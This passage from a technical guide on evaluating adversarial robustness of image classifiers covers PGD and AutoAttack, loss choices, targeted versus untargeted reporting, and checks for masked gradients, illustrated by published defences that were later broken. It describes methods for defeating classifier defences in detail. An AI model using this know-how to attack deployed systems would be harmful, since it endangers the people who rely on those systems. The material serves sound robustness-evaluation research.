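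Evaluators with little compute can also change the loss during a run. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on 25 networks and found no loss that was always best. On one CIFAR-10 network, the margin loss reduced accuracy to 51.88%, compared with 56.00% for cross-entropy, but on another cross-entropy was stronger, reducing accuracy to 46.28% compared with 47.44%. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss halfway through gave a lower accuracy than either alone on all 25 networks. The improvement over the better single loss averaged about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

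This recovers much, but not all, of the benefit of using targets. Croce and Hein also tested five of these CIFAR-10 networks. Their targeted version of Auto-PGD, with nine times as many steps, left accuracies 0.3 to 1 percentage point lower than the best alternating attack did.

### Losses whose gradient vanishes

Very large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, as they did for the defence of Atzmon and colleagues. This can also happen in undefended networks.

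Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained undefended networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They tested one ResNet-20 on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, and the gradient at the first step of PGD was exactly zero for all 1,000. In a worked example from another set of images, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, so the probability of the wrong class was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit arithmetic turned into zero.

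On a ResNet-20 trained with ambiguous marks as well, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 16.8% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255. Accuracy should never rise with the budget, so this rise alone shows that the attack was failing. At a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole image, but accuracy was still 64.4%. With the margin loss, accuracy was zero at all three budgets.

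Mahmood and colleagues warn that random starts are not a reliable remedy, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step. A targeted loss should help. With only two classes here, the untargeted and targeted attacks have the same goal, but their cross-entropy losses have different gradients. The untargeted attack minimises the probability of the true class, and its gradient is proportional to the wrong class's tiny probability. The targeted attack maximises the logarithm of the wrong class's probability, and its gradient is proportional to the true class's probability, which is almost 1. This is one reason running both attacks can expose a fault even when they have the same goal.

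For classifiers with more classes, evaluators can use the loss that mostly did better than cross-entropy in Croce and Hein's comparison with Square Attack. Its name is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, and the targeted version is

(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2),

where z₍₁₎ is the highest logit, z₍₃₎ the third-highest and z₍₄₎ the fourth-highest. The denominator includes the fourth logit because the untargeted version's denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, would cause a problem if the target ranked third. While the label is correct, the top and bottom of the fraction would then be the same apart from their sign, so the loss would be stuck at −1 with no gradient. The untargeted version needs at least three classes and the targeted one at least four, so neither works on the ballot networks, and Mahmood and colleagues used only the numerator, which is the margin loss.

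Across 43 networks, Auto-PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The margin loss was sometimes as much as 21 points worse than DLR, but never more than 5 points better.

Another solution keeps the cross-entropy but first divides all the logits by the gap between the two highest. The top two logits then differ by exactly 1, so no class can have a probability above 73%. In the ballot example, the wrong class would have a probability of 27% instead of zero. The attack treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which scaling minimises the worst-case rounding error for both untargeted and targeted attacks. They report that attacks using the resulting loss are stronger than those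 using cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

To check for vanishing gradients, an evaluator can count the zeros in the gradient at the first step, then divide all the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, repeating the attack each time. If accuracy changes much, the loss function is causing the gradients to vanish.

### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines untargeted and targeted attacks and uses the same settings for every network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts in an evaluation.

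| Part | Type | What it optimises | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | untargeted | cross-entropy | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD | targeted | targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 targets |
| FAB | targeted | size of the change | 100 steps for each of 9 targets |
| Square Attack | untargeted | margin, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them produces any wrong label. It therefore measures accuracy against an untargeted attacker, even though two of the attacks use targets. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes the same point about RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers that uses AutoAttack.

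Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, rather than maximizing the loss within the budget. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one target, so the computation per target does not grow with the number of classes.

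Croce and Hein kept the untargeted cross-entropy attack because it worked best on randomised defences. Against these defences, AutoAttack uses only untargeted losses and averages each gradient over 20 runs of the classifier. It leaves out FAB, whose altered images lie so close to the decision boundary that a slightly different random draw often restores the right label.

The four parts often break different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 69.62% under the cross-entropy attack, 29.73% under targeted Auto-PGD and 29.10% under FAB, but 26.93% under all four parts together. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable part. Across 49 networks, it was at most 12 percentage points behind the best part, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

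### AutoAttack's standing in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the tool RobustBench currently uses, and researchers often use it outside the leaderboard too.

AutoAttack still finds errors that ordinary PGD misses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a set of ImageNet networks from RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. The difference can change a ranking: one network had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and another 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the first fell to 42.4% and the second to 43.1%. The study used 1,000 images, so the second network's 0.7-point lead may not hold on a larger sample.

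Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, which makes its reported accuracies about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This is acceptable for comparing networks within one study, but the figures need a warning if they appear next to full AutoAttack results.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution and makes changes that are easy to detect. Detectability does not affect a claim about a norm budget, because the claim covers every change within the budget, detectable or not.

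AutoAttack fails more seriously on certain kinds of defence. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of defences that use a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. PGD with gradients averaged over the defence's random draws was more effective. The paper still evaluates its own defence of this type with AutoAttack, to allow comparison with adversarial training, so the accuracies it reports may well be too high.

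Standard attacks can also fail when a defence changes what counts as an error. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives every class a second, "dummy" logit. A CIFAR-10 classifier then has 20 logits, and an image with "dummy cat" as its highest logit still gets the label "cat". Training steers adversarial examples of cats into the dummy class. Raising "dummy cat" above "cat" meets the objective of a standard untargeted loss but doesn't change the label. Targeting "dog" does not fully solve this, because "dog" can overtake "cat" while "dummy cat" stays above both.

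The new attack, DAWA, lowers the logits for "cat" and "dummy cat" together and gives more weight to whichever is harder to beat. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a leading defence of this kind had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. Yu and colleagues also compared attack types on one version of the defence. Accuracy was 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% after 100 untargeted steps of DAWA, and 26.42% after 1,000 steps that combined untargeted and targeted losses. Correcting the loss clearly mattered most. The final nine-point drop is not due to the targets alone, because the combined attack used ten times as many steps.

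## Stating which attack type was used

The phrase "accuracy under attack" can describe quite different results, depending on what the attacker was trying to do. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack leaves 300 of them correct. In a separate test, the evaluator gives each of the 1,000 images one randomly chosen target class and attacks again. This time 550 images keep the right label, 300 get the target label, and 150 get some other wrong label. The developers could truthfully write any of the following:

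- Accuracy under an untargeted attack is 30%.
- Accuracy under a targeted attack is 55%.
- The attacker gets the chosen class for 30% of the images, so the defence stops 70% of targeted attacks.

The gap between 55% and 70% comes from the 150 images that received a wrong label other than the target. If the attacker tries to get a cat labelled "ship" and the classifier outputs "dog", the targeted attack has failed, but the classifier is still wrong. An evaluator testing a claim of untargeted robustness should count these images as errors, along with the 300 that received the target label. The 30% may then fall further.

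Success rates also differ in their denominators. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides untargeted successes by the number of images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, but divides targeted successes by the number of all test images. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the paper lists an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 48.3% under an untargeted gradient attack. The success rate by its formula is therefore about 45%, not the 52% found by subtracting 48.3 from 100.

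### How the choice of target moves the number

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three ways to choose a target class. In the average case, the attacker picks a wrong class at random. In the other two, the attacker tries every wrong class and reports either the easiest one to reach (best case) or the hardest (worst case).

The same classifier can give very different results depending on how the target class is chosen. If a perfect attacker could get each CIFAR-10 photograph misclassified as only two of the nine wrong classes, the success rate would be 100% for the easiest target, 22% for a random one and 0% for the hardest. Only the 100% figure shows that the classifier has no robustness to untargeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, but often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack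 for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

"Best" and "worst" here are from the attacker's point of view. Defence papers often use "worst case" to mean the lowest accuracy under any attack, which is close to the opposite, so anyone reporting a worst case should state whether it is the attacker's or the defender's.

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 random targets to approximate the best and worst cases. This works well if the attack can reach many classes, but if it can reach only one of the 999 wrong classes, a sample of 100 will miss that class about 90% of the time.

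Another common target is the class that the classifier considers least likely for the unaltered image. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced it to produce more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, such as "airplane" for a dog. An attack that succeeds is therefore impressive, but because success is hard, resisting the attack is only weak evidence that a defence works.

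The success rate of a targeted attack can vary widely with the target. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) compares four ways of making a single change that works on many images. The most successful method made the classifier label toy poodles as Maltese dogs 99.8% of the time and perfume as padlocks 76.4% of the time. For the least successful method, the figures were 42.4% and zero.

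Random targets also add some chance variation. On 1,000 images, drawing new targets can easily change the success rate by a couple of percentage points, so evaluators should use the same saved list of targets for every defence they compare.

### The case of Adversarial Logit Pairing

The best-known dispute over attack types concerns a defence for ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on pairs of images, each consisting of an original and an adversarial version of it. They added a penalty to the usual training loss J:

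J + (λ/m) Σ L(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))

Here f(xᵢ) and f(x̃ᵢ) are the logits for the original and the altered image, L measures how far apart the logits are, m is the number of pairs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty was meant to train the network to treat the two images as showing the same thing.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier defence in their comparison and 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training. All of their ImageNet attacks were targeted, at either a random class or the least likely one, and none took more than ten steps. In the body of the paper, they justified using targeted attacks by citing advice from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that targeted accuracy is more meaningful on ImageNet. In the abstract, they gave the 27.9% without saying that the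 attacks were targeted.

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with random targets, the same type of attack the defence was meant to resist. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network assigned the target class to 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

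Changing the attack type therefore made a difference of only half a percentage point on this network. Most of the fall came from running the attack for more steps. Using the released evaluation code, Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy sharply just by raising the number of steps from the default 20 to 100. They also plotted the loss around some images and found that the defence sometimes made it bumpier, so gradient attacks took longer but still succeeded.

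Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) provide cleaner evidence in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, because they kept both the network and the attack type fixed. They attacked another released network, this one for TinyImageNet, with random targets throughout. The table compares the results.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues' unreleased ImageNet network | targeted, up to 10 steps | 27.9% |
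| Released ImageNet network | random targets, up to 1,000 steps | 0.6% |
| Released ImageNet network | untargeted, up to 1,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Released TinyImageNet network | random targets, 10 steps | 31.8% |
| Released TinyImageNet network | random targets, 400 larger steps | 10.0% |
| Released TinyImageNet network | the same, with 100 random starts | 3.6% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result of Engstrom and colleagues but said that the figures in their own paper came from different, unreleased networks. The 27.9% came from an Inception network, whereas Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual network. Kannan and colleagues also reported a clean accuracy of about 72%, but Dong and colleagues measured only 49.0% for the public network they tested. Nobody outside the original team could check the 27.9%, which illustrates why the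 2019 checklist asks developers to release the exact model they evaluated.

Mosbach and colleagues add that the network in the 0.6% test was trained only on clean images, apart from the pairing penalty, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training. But the combination did not do much better. Under the strongest attack on TinyImageNet, networks trained entirely on adversarial examples had 16.3% accuracy without the penalty and 16.5% with it, and the penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. When the training images were half clean and half adversarial, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 9.4% to 13.5%, a real gain but far short of the original claim.

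So stating the attack type would not have fixed this evaluation. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. This check would very probably have exposed the problem.

### Are untargeted errors on ImageNet trivial?

ImageNet has many classes that even people confuse. Athalye and colleagues argue that labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman, for example, may not mean much, so they gave each ImageNet photograph a random target class.

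There is good evidence that untargeted errors are often of this kind. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples made on one network that also fooled another. The second network gave about 71% of them a label that was already among its five most likely for the unaltered image. When the original showed a dog or another canine, 84.6% of the wrong labels were other canine classes. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so random labels would be canine only about 13% of the time. The study used large changes, up to 38/255 for PGD, and tested how well they transferred between undefended networks, so the percentages may be different for a white-box attack on a defence.

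The objection is that random targets are a sensible test of an attack but a lenient test of a defence. An attacker who can produce any requested class has shown more than one who can only cause some error, but a defence that stops one random target per image leaves 998 other wrong classes untested. Engstrom and colleagues, one of whom was behind the original advice, say that the advice was about evaluating attacks and does not extend to training a defence or showing that it is secure. Athalye and colleagues had used random targets to reduce the accuracy of two ImageNet defences to 1% and 0%. Those results show that the defences are not robust to untargeted attacks either, but high accuracy under the same attack would not have established such robustness.

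Random targets can include near-identical classes, since about one in eight random targets for a photograph of a dog is another canine. More importantly, Kannan and colleagues count an image as an error if the attack produces any wrong label, whether or not it is the target. If an attack aimed at "teapot" changes a German shepherd's label to "Doberman", it therefore still lowers their accuracy figure. Only the rate at which images are classified as the attacker's target excludes most of these errors.

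If near-identical classes are the concern, it is better to define directly which errors are harmless. Ozbulak and colleagues call for evaluations that take ImageNet's class hierarchy into account. For example, an evaluator could group all dog breeds and count an error only if the predicted label is outside the group. The attack should then target classes outside the group, because an ordinary untargeted attack may stop at the nearest breed. The grouping has to suit the application, since confusing two similar mushrooms could harm someone using a foraging app.

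### A ranking that depended on the attack type

The attack type can also affect which of two defences looks better. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) added blocks that smooth the internal feature maps of a ResNet-152 network. They trained networks with and without these blocks on adversarial examples with random targets, then tested them on ImageNet against attacks with random targets and a budget of 16/255.

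| Test | Plain network | With denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 62.32% | 65.30% |
| Random targets, 10 steps | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| Random targets, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |

The denoising network led by a little over three points, no matter how long the attack ran. Gowal and colleagues later tested both networks with their multi-targeted attack, which is an untargeted test, and found them level. The denoising network still led under ordinary untargeted PGD.

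Gowal and colleagues note that their result does not necessarily contradict the original one, because the two tests measure different things. They suggest that the denoising blocks reduce the number of wrong classes an attack can reach. This would help against attacks with random targets, but an untargeted attack needs only one reachable class. It would also explain why ordinary PGD, which is least reliable when few classes are reachable, made the denoising network look better.

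The tie may not be exact. Gowal and colleagues give clean accuracies for the first 1,000 test images, and if they ran the attacks on the same images, the sample could be too small to show a real difference of one or two points. The denoising network's lead under random targets is about the same as its lead on unaltered images, so that lead is weak evidence of extra robustness.

Xie and colleagues state the attack type clearly in their experiments section, but in their abstract they compare 55.7% accuracy with the earlier 27.9% and mention only "PGD white-box attacks". A reader of the abstract could easily assume both figures are accuracy under untargeted attacks.

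### When a targeted claim is the right one

Some attackers gain only from particular errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless ones that the detector blocks. Similarly, someone who wants to upload an explicit picture to a website needs its image filter to label the picture "safe", and gains nothing from an attack that gets a holiday photograph labelled "explicit".

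In these cases the harm determines the targets, so the evaluator should not draw them at random. A suitable test works as follows:

1. List the harmful pairs of true class and wrong class before running any attack.
2. Take test images only from the true classes on the list.
3. Attack every harmful target for each image, and count the image as an error if any of them succeeds.
4. Report the share of images for which none succeeded, and name the pairs.

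A stranger can open a face-recognition lock with 50 authorised users by passing as any one of them. Testing whether each stranger can pass as one randomly chosen user would badly understate the risk, because an attacker can choose whichever of the 50 is easiest to impersonate.

A claim of robustness to targeted attacks is narrower than a claim of robustness to untargeted ones, but it is no less useful if it covers every error that matters. It becomes misleading when readers take it to mean protection against all errors.

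### What to write

Benchmarks can easily make the attack type clear. Dong and colleagues name it in the captions of their result figures, give separate formulas for untargeted and targeted success, and explain that they drew one random target for each image. They tested both Adversarial Logit Pairing and feature denoising this way. A paper that reports full AutoAttack results should also label them "untargeted".

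A poor reporting sentence looks like this (the figures here and below are invented):

"Our defence achieves 58% robustness against PGD on ImageNet."

It leaves out the attack type, the norm, the budget and the number of steps, and "robustness" could mean either accuracy or the share of targeted attacks that failed. A better version would be:

"On 5,000 random ImageNet validation images, the classifier's accuracy was 65% without an attack and 31% under an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. An image counted as an error if any of 20 PGD runs of 200 steps produced a wrong label. The targeted attack used the same budget, number of runs and number of steps, with one uniformly random target class per image. Under this attack, the classifier gave the true class for 58% of images and the target class for 24%."

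## Combining the results, and broken defences that pass such checks

An evaluator who has run several attacks should count an image as robust only if every one of them failed on it. Real attackers don't have to pick one method for the whole test set. They can try everything on each image and keep whatever works. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the classifier still labels image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

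accuracy under attack = average over all images x of the minimum over all attacks a of c(a, x).

Many papers instead compute the average accuracy under each attack and report the lowest. This figure is never below the per-image one and may be well above it. Carlini and colleagues say in their 2019 checklist that the two are often very close in practice, but they still recommend the per-image version because it avoids comparisons in which defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another. Such comparisons mean little if one of the attacks is weak.

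Pooling attacks needs care when the defence is randomised, because each extra attack gives the defence another chance to make a mistake by luck. The evaluator should rerun each altered image with fresh randomness before counting it as an error, as with random noise.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator tests a defence on 1,000 images, of which the classifier labels 870 correctly. The untargeted and multi-targeted attacks succeed on 256 of the same images.

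| Attack | Images broken | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 870 | 87.0% |
| Untargeted PGD | 270 | 600 | 60.0% |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 295 | 575 | 57.5% |
| Random noise, 10,000 draws per image | 2 | 868 | 86.8% |
| Any of the three | 310 | 560 | 56.0% |

The two PGD attacks together break 270 + 295 − 256 = 309 images. Noise breaks two images, one of which is already among these, so the total is 310. Reporting only the best single attack would have overstated accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

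The evaluator also runs a verifier on all 870 images. It certifies 410, and none of these is among the 310 that the attacks broke. The verifier can't decide the other 150 that survived the attacks. Robust accuracy on these 1,000 images is therefore between 41% and 56%. As estimates for new photographs, both figures have a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

The overlap between the PGD attacks can't reliably show how many vulnerable images both missed. The untargeted attack broke 87% of the images that the multi-targeted attack broke. If the attacks failed independently, it would also break about 87% of all vulnerable images, so there would be about 311 of them, only two more than the PGD attacks found. But both attacks follow gradients of the same network, so masked gradients would make them miss the same images, and the overlap could be high even if hundreds of vulnerable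 images remained.

That is why the evaluator has to investigate the one new noise error, even though it changes accuracy by only 0.1 points. Noise doesn't use gradients, and it is so weak that PGD should easily break any image that noise can break. Suppose the evaluator finds that the attack's loss had almost no gradient on this image, switches to another loss and reruns the attack on every image. The repaired attack breaks 40 of the 150 undecided images. Accuracy under attack falls to 52%, and 110 images remain undecided.

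### The expected order of the results

Once the evaluator has all these figures, they should fall in this order:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under white-box attacks ≤ accuracy under black-box attacks ≤ accuracy under random noise ≤ clean accuracy

Black-box attacks here include both guided searches, such as Square Attack, and transfer attacks, which compute altered images on a different network and then try them on the defence.

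If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any attack. The best white-box attack is at least as strong as any black-box attack, but PGD is only one white-box attack and may be set up badly, so a black-box attack can do better than PGD. When this happens, a stronger white-box attack exists, and the evaluator should look for it.

The table adds some related checks from the 2019 checklist.

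| Violation | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| An attack breaks a certified image | Faulty proof, mismatched settings or rounding | Recompute the image's distance and margin |
| Noise breaks an image that white-box attacks miss | Too few starting points, unsuitable loss or masked gradients | Restart PGD near the noisy image |
| Noise breaks more images than a guided search | Rounded or random scores give the search no guidance | Use the raw logits, or average over several runs |
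| Square Attack does much better than PGD | Vanishing or masked gradients | Change the loss or rescale the logits |
| A transfer attack does better than white-box attacks | Masked gradients | Compute gradients on a smoother copy of the defence |
| One step does better than many | Steps too large, or masked gradients | Plot the loss after each step |
| Doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy | The attack has not converged | Keep doubling until accuracy stops falling |
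| A larger budget raises accuracy | The attack is failing | Count the zeros in the gradient |
| Some images survive an unlimited budget | Programming error or useless gradients | Repair the attack, then repeat the evaluation |

A few exceptions on individual images are normal, since no attack finds every adversarial example. Carlini and colleagues expect "very few instances" in which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient-based one fails.

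Results in the expected order are much weaker evidence than results that violate it. Suppose accuracy is 85% without an attack, 84% under noise, 80% under Square Attack and 75% under PGD. This is the expected order, but robust accuracy could still be zero if each attack fails for its own reason. Similar failures have happened often with published defences.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

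The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had all passed peer review, and almost all of their developers had tried adapted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues offered every team their code or adversarial examples. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the originals, usually little more than gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. The researchers sort the lessons into themes, and most defences illustrate more than one.

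| Lesson | Defences that illustrate it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the one or two components that matter and target those | 6 |
| Choose an easier objective, such as a targeted one | 6 |
| Make sure a higher loss really means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try other ways of optimising the loss, including black-box search | 5 |
| Use a strong adapted attack when combining the defence with adversarial training | 3 |

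The fourth lesson is that more computation can't fix a badly chosen attack objective. Suppose a defence rejects any image with a detector score above 1, and the attacker maximises the wrong class's lead minus the detector score. One altered image has a lead of 9 and a detector score of 5, so its total is 4. Another has a lead of 0.5 and a detector score of 0.5, so its total is 0. A perfect optimiser would return the first image, which the detector rejects, even though the second would have fooled both the classifier and the detector.

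A black-box search that maximises the same total would fail in the same way. PGD would probably still do a little better than the search, and the search would do better than noise, so you couldn't detect the failure from the order of the results.

### Masked gradients that AutoAttack does not expose

AutoAttack has a good record on many published defences. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases the accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper reported.

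A developer could defeat both AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack by combining masked gradients with randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that this can happen with ordinary components. The networks have a fully differentiable front end, with no step such as JPEG compression that would obviously spoil the gradients, yet the training recipe produced gradient masking every time, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

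Square Attack partly worked against single networks of this kind, but simple randomised ensembles of them easily defeated it. By the paper's estimate, these ensembles come close to the best known accuracy under AutoAttack while keeping almost all of their clean accuracy, although they have almost no real robustness. An evaluator who relied on Square Attack to reveal masked gradients would probably have seen nothing wrong. The high clean accuracy should raise some suspicion, though, because adversarial training usually lowers it by several points.

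In September 2021, AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks that warn when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, such as in cases of randomness or zero gradients, according to a copy of its documentation on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The RobustBench leaderboard also flags a model if Square Attack leaves it with lower accuracy than the gradient attacks do. This flag automates the check in one row of the table of violations, so it can miss a flawed evaluation when Square Attack fails too.

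### Signs of failure inside an attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for trouble in the attack's own calculations instead of comparing final accuracies. They define six warning signs:

1. The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
2. The loss is unstable. The evaluator draws 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image, and the loss changes by an average of at least 10%.
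3. The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that the classifier labels correctly.
4. The best loss was still improving at the end. The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement.
5. The attack fools a stand-in for the defence but not the defence itself.
6. The attack fails even without a limit on the size of the change.

The third fault affected the PGD implementations in four attack libraries that were widely used at the time, including Foolbox and Torchattacks. The fix is to return the best image found during the attack.

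Pintor and colleagues applied the six checks to seven defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong, and at least one warning sign appeared in every case. They then repaired each attack and measured accuracy on 100 images per defence. The table also shows two versions of Auto-PGD.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
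| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 100 was enough to break Ensemble Diversity. The attack on the distillation defence had to use the logits instead of the saturated probabilities. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the output jump. Averaging the gradient over 2,000 nearby points made the attack on it more effective, but some warning signs remained, so the measured 9% accuracy under attack may still be too high.

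The two Auto-PGD columns show that one standard attack is not enough. Against *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, Auto-PGD left 68% accuracy with the DLR loss but 3% with the cross-entropy loss. Against defensive distillation, only the cross-entropy version failed. Both versions did badly against JPEG compression because Auto-PGD could not run on the real defence and had to attack the network without the compression step.

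False alarms are harder to judge. No sign appeared for an undefended network or for one adversarially trained network, both of which had sound evaluations. But when Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six more recent defences, unlimited attacks failed on between two and ten of the ten images tried for each, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That seems too strong if it means that the accuracies are far off. One of the six defences is by Rebuffi and colleagues, whose work Zimmermann and colleagues list among the variants of adversarial training that have held up over time. A failed unlimited attack shows that the attack could be better, but not how much accuracy would fall at the stated budget.

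Pintor and colleagues also warn against treating the absence of all six signs as evidence of robustness. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has no bugs.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, then check whether the original attack finds one. For each image, the test works as follows:

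1. Draw many slightly altered copies well inside the budget, and at least one copy at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the values that this layer would receive.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner copies and the original image one label and the edge copies another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have about the same range as the original ones, since very large or small logits can affect the attack.
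5. Run the attack on the new two-class network. Any edge copy would count as a success, so a failure means that the attack missed an adversarial example.
6. Run a random-noise attack with about the same number of queries, to measure how hard the problem is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They tried the test on thirteen published defences with ℓ∞ budgets. Other researchers had already broken eleven of them, so the original evaluations were known to be weak. The test flagged nine of the eleven.

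It also flagged the two defences that nobody had broken yet. One was by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack scored 0.04. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze the network's batch-normalisation averages and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0, and the defence's accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other, by Yang and colleagues, includes a detector that rejects suspicious images. The test for such defences has two parts. The attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts in the first part, and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to do well on both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack that also imitated the internal features of an unaltered image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

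Two weak evaluations passed the test. One used predicted labels instead of true ones, a mistake the test can't detect because its two-class network labels every unaltered image correctly. In the other, random noise succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to distinguish a good attack from a bad one.

The test's difficulty depends on choices such as how many inner copies the evaluator draws and where the new decision boundary lies. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. Developers therefore have some room to help their own attack pass, so they should always report the noise attack's success rate with the test score. A score of 0.98 is nearly worthless if noise succeeds 95% of the time, but impressive if the noise rate is 5%.

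A pass also doesn't show that the attack will find the defence's original adversarial examples, which may be harder to find than the planted ones. The test is most useful when an attack fails it. The defence might still be robust, but its evaluation gives no reason to think so.

### A 2026 defence that argues from the order of the results

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* proposes a classifier made of units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. Its developers pretrain it to predict one altered view of an image from another and use no adversarial examples in training. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.81%. The table gives its accuracy under each attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

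| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack, version for randomised defences | 76.63% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

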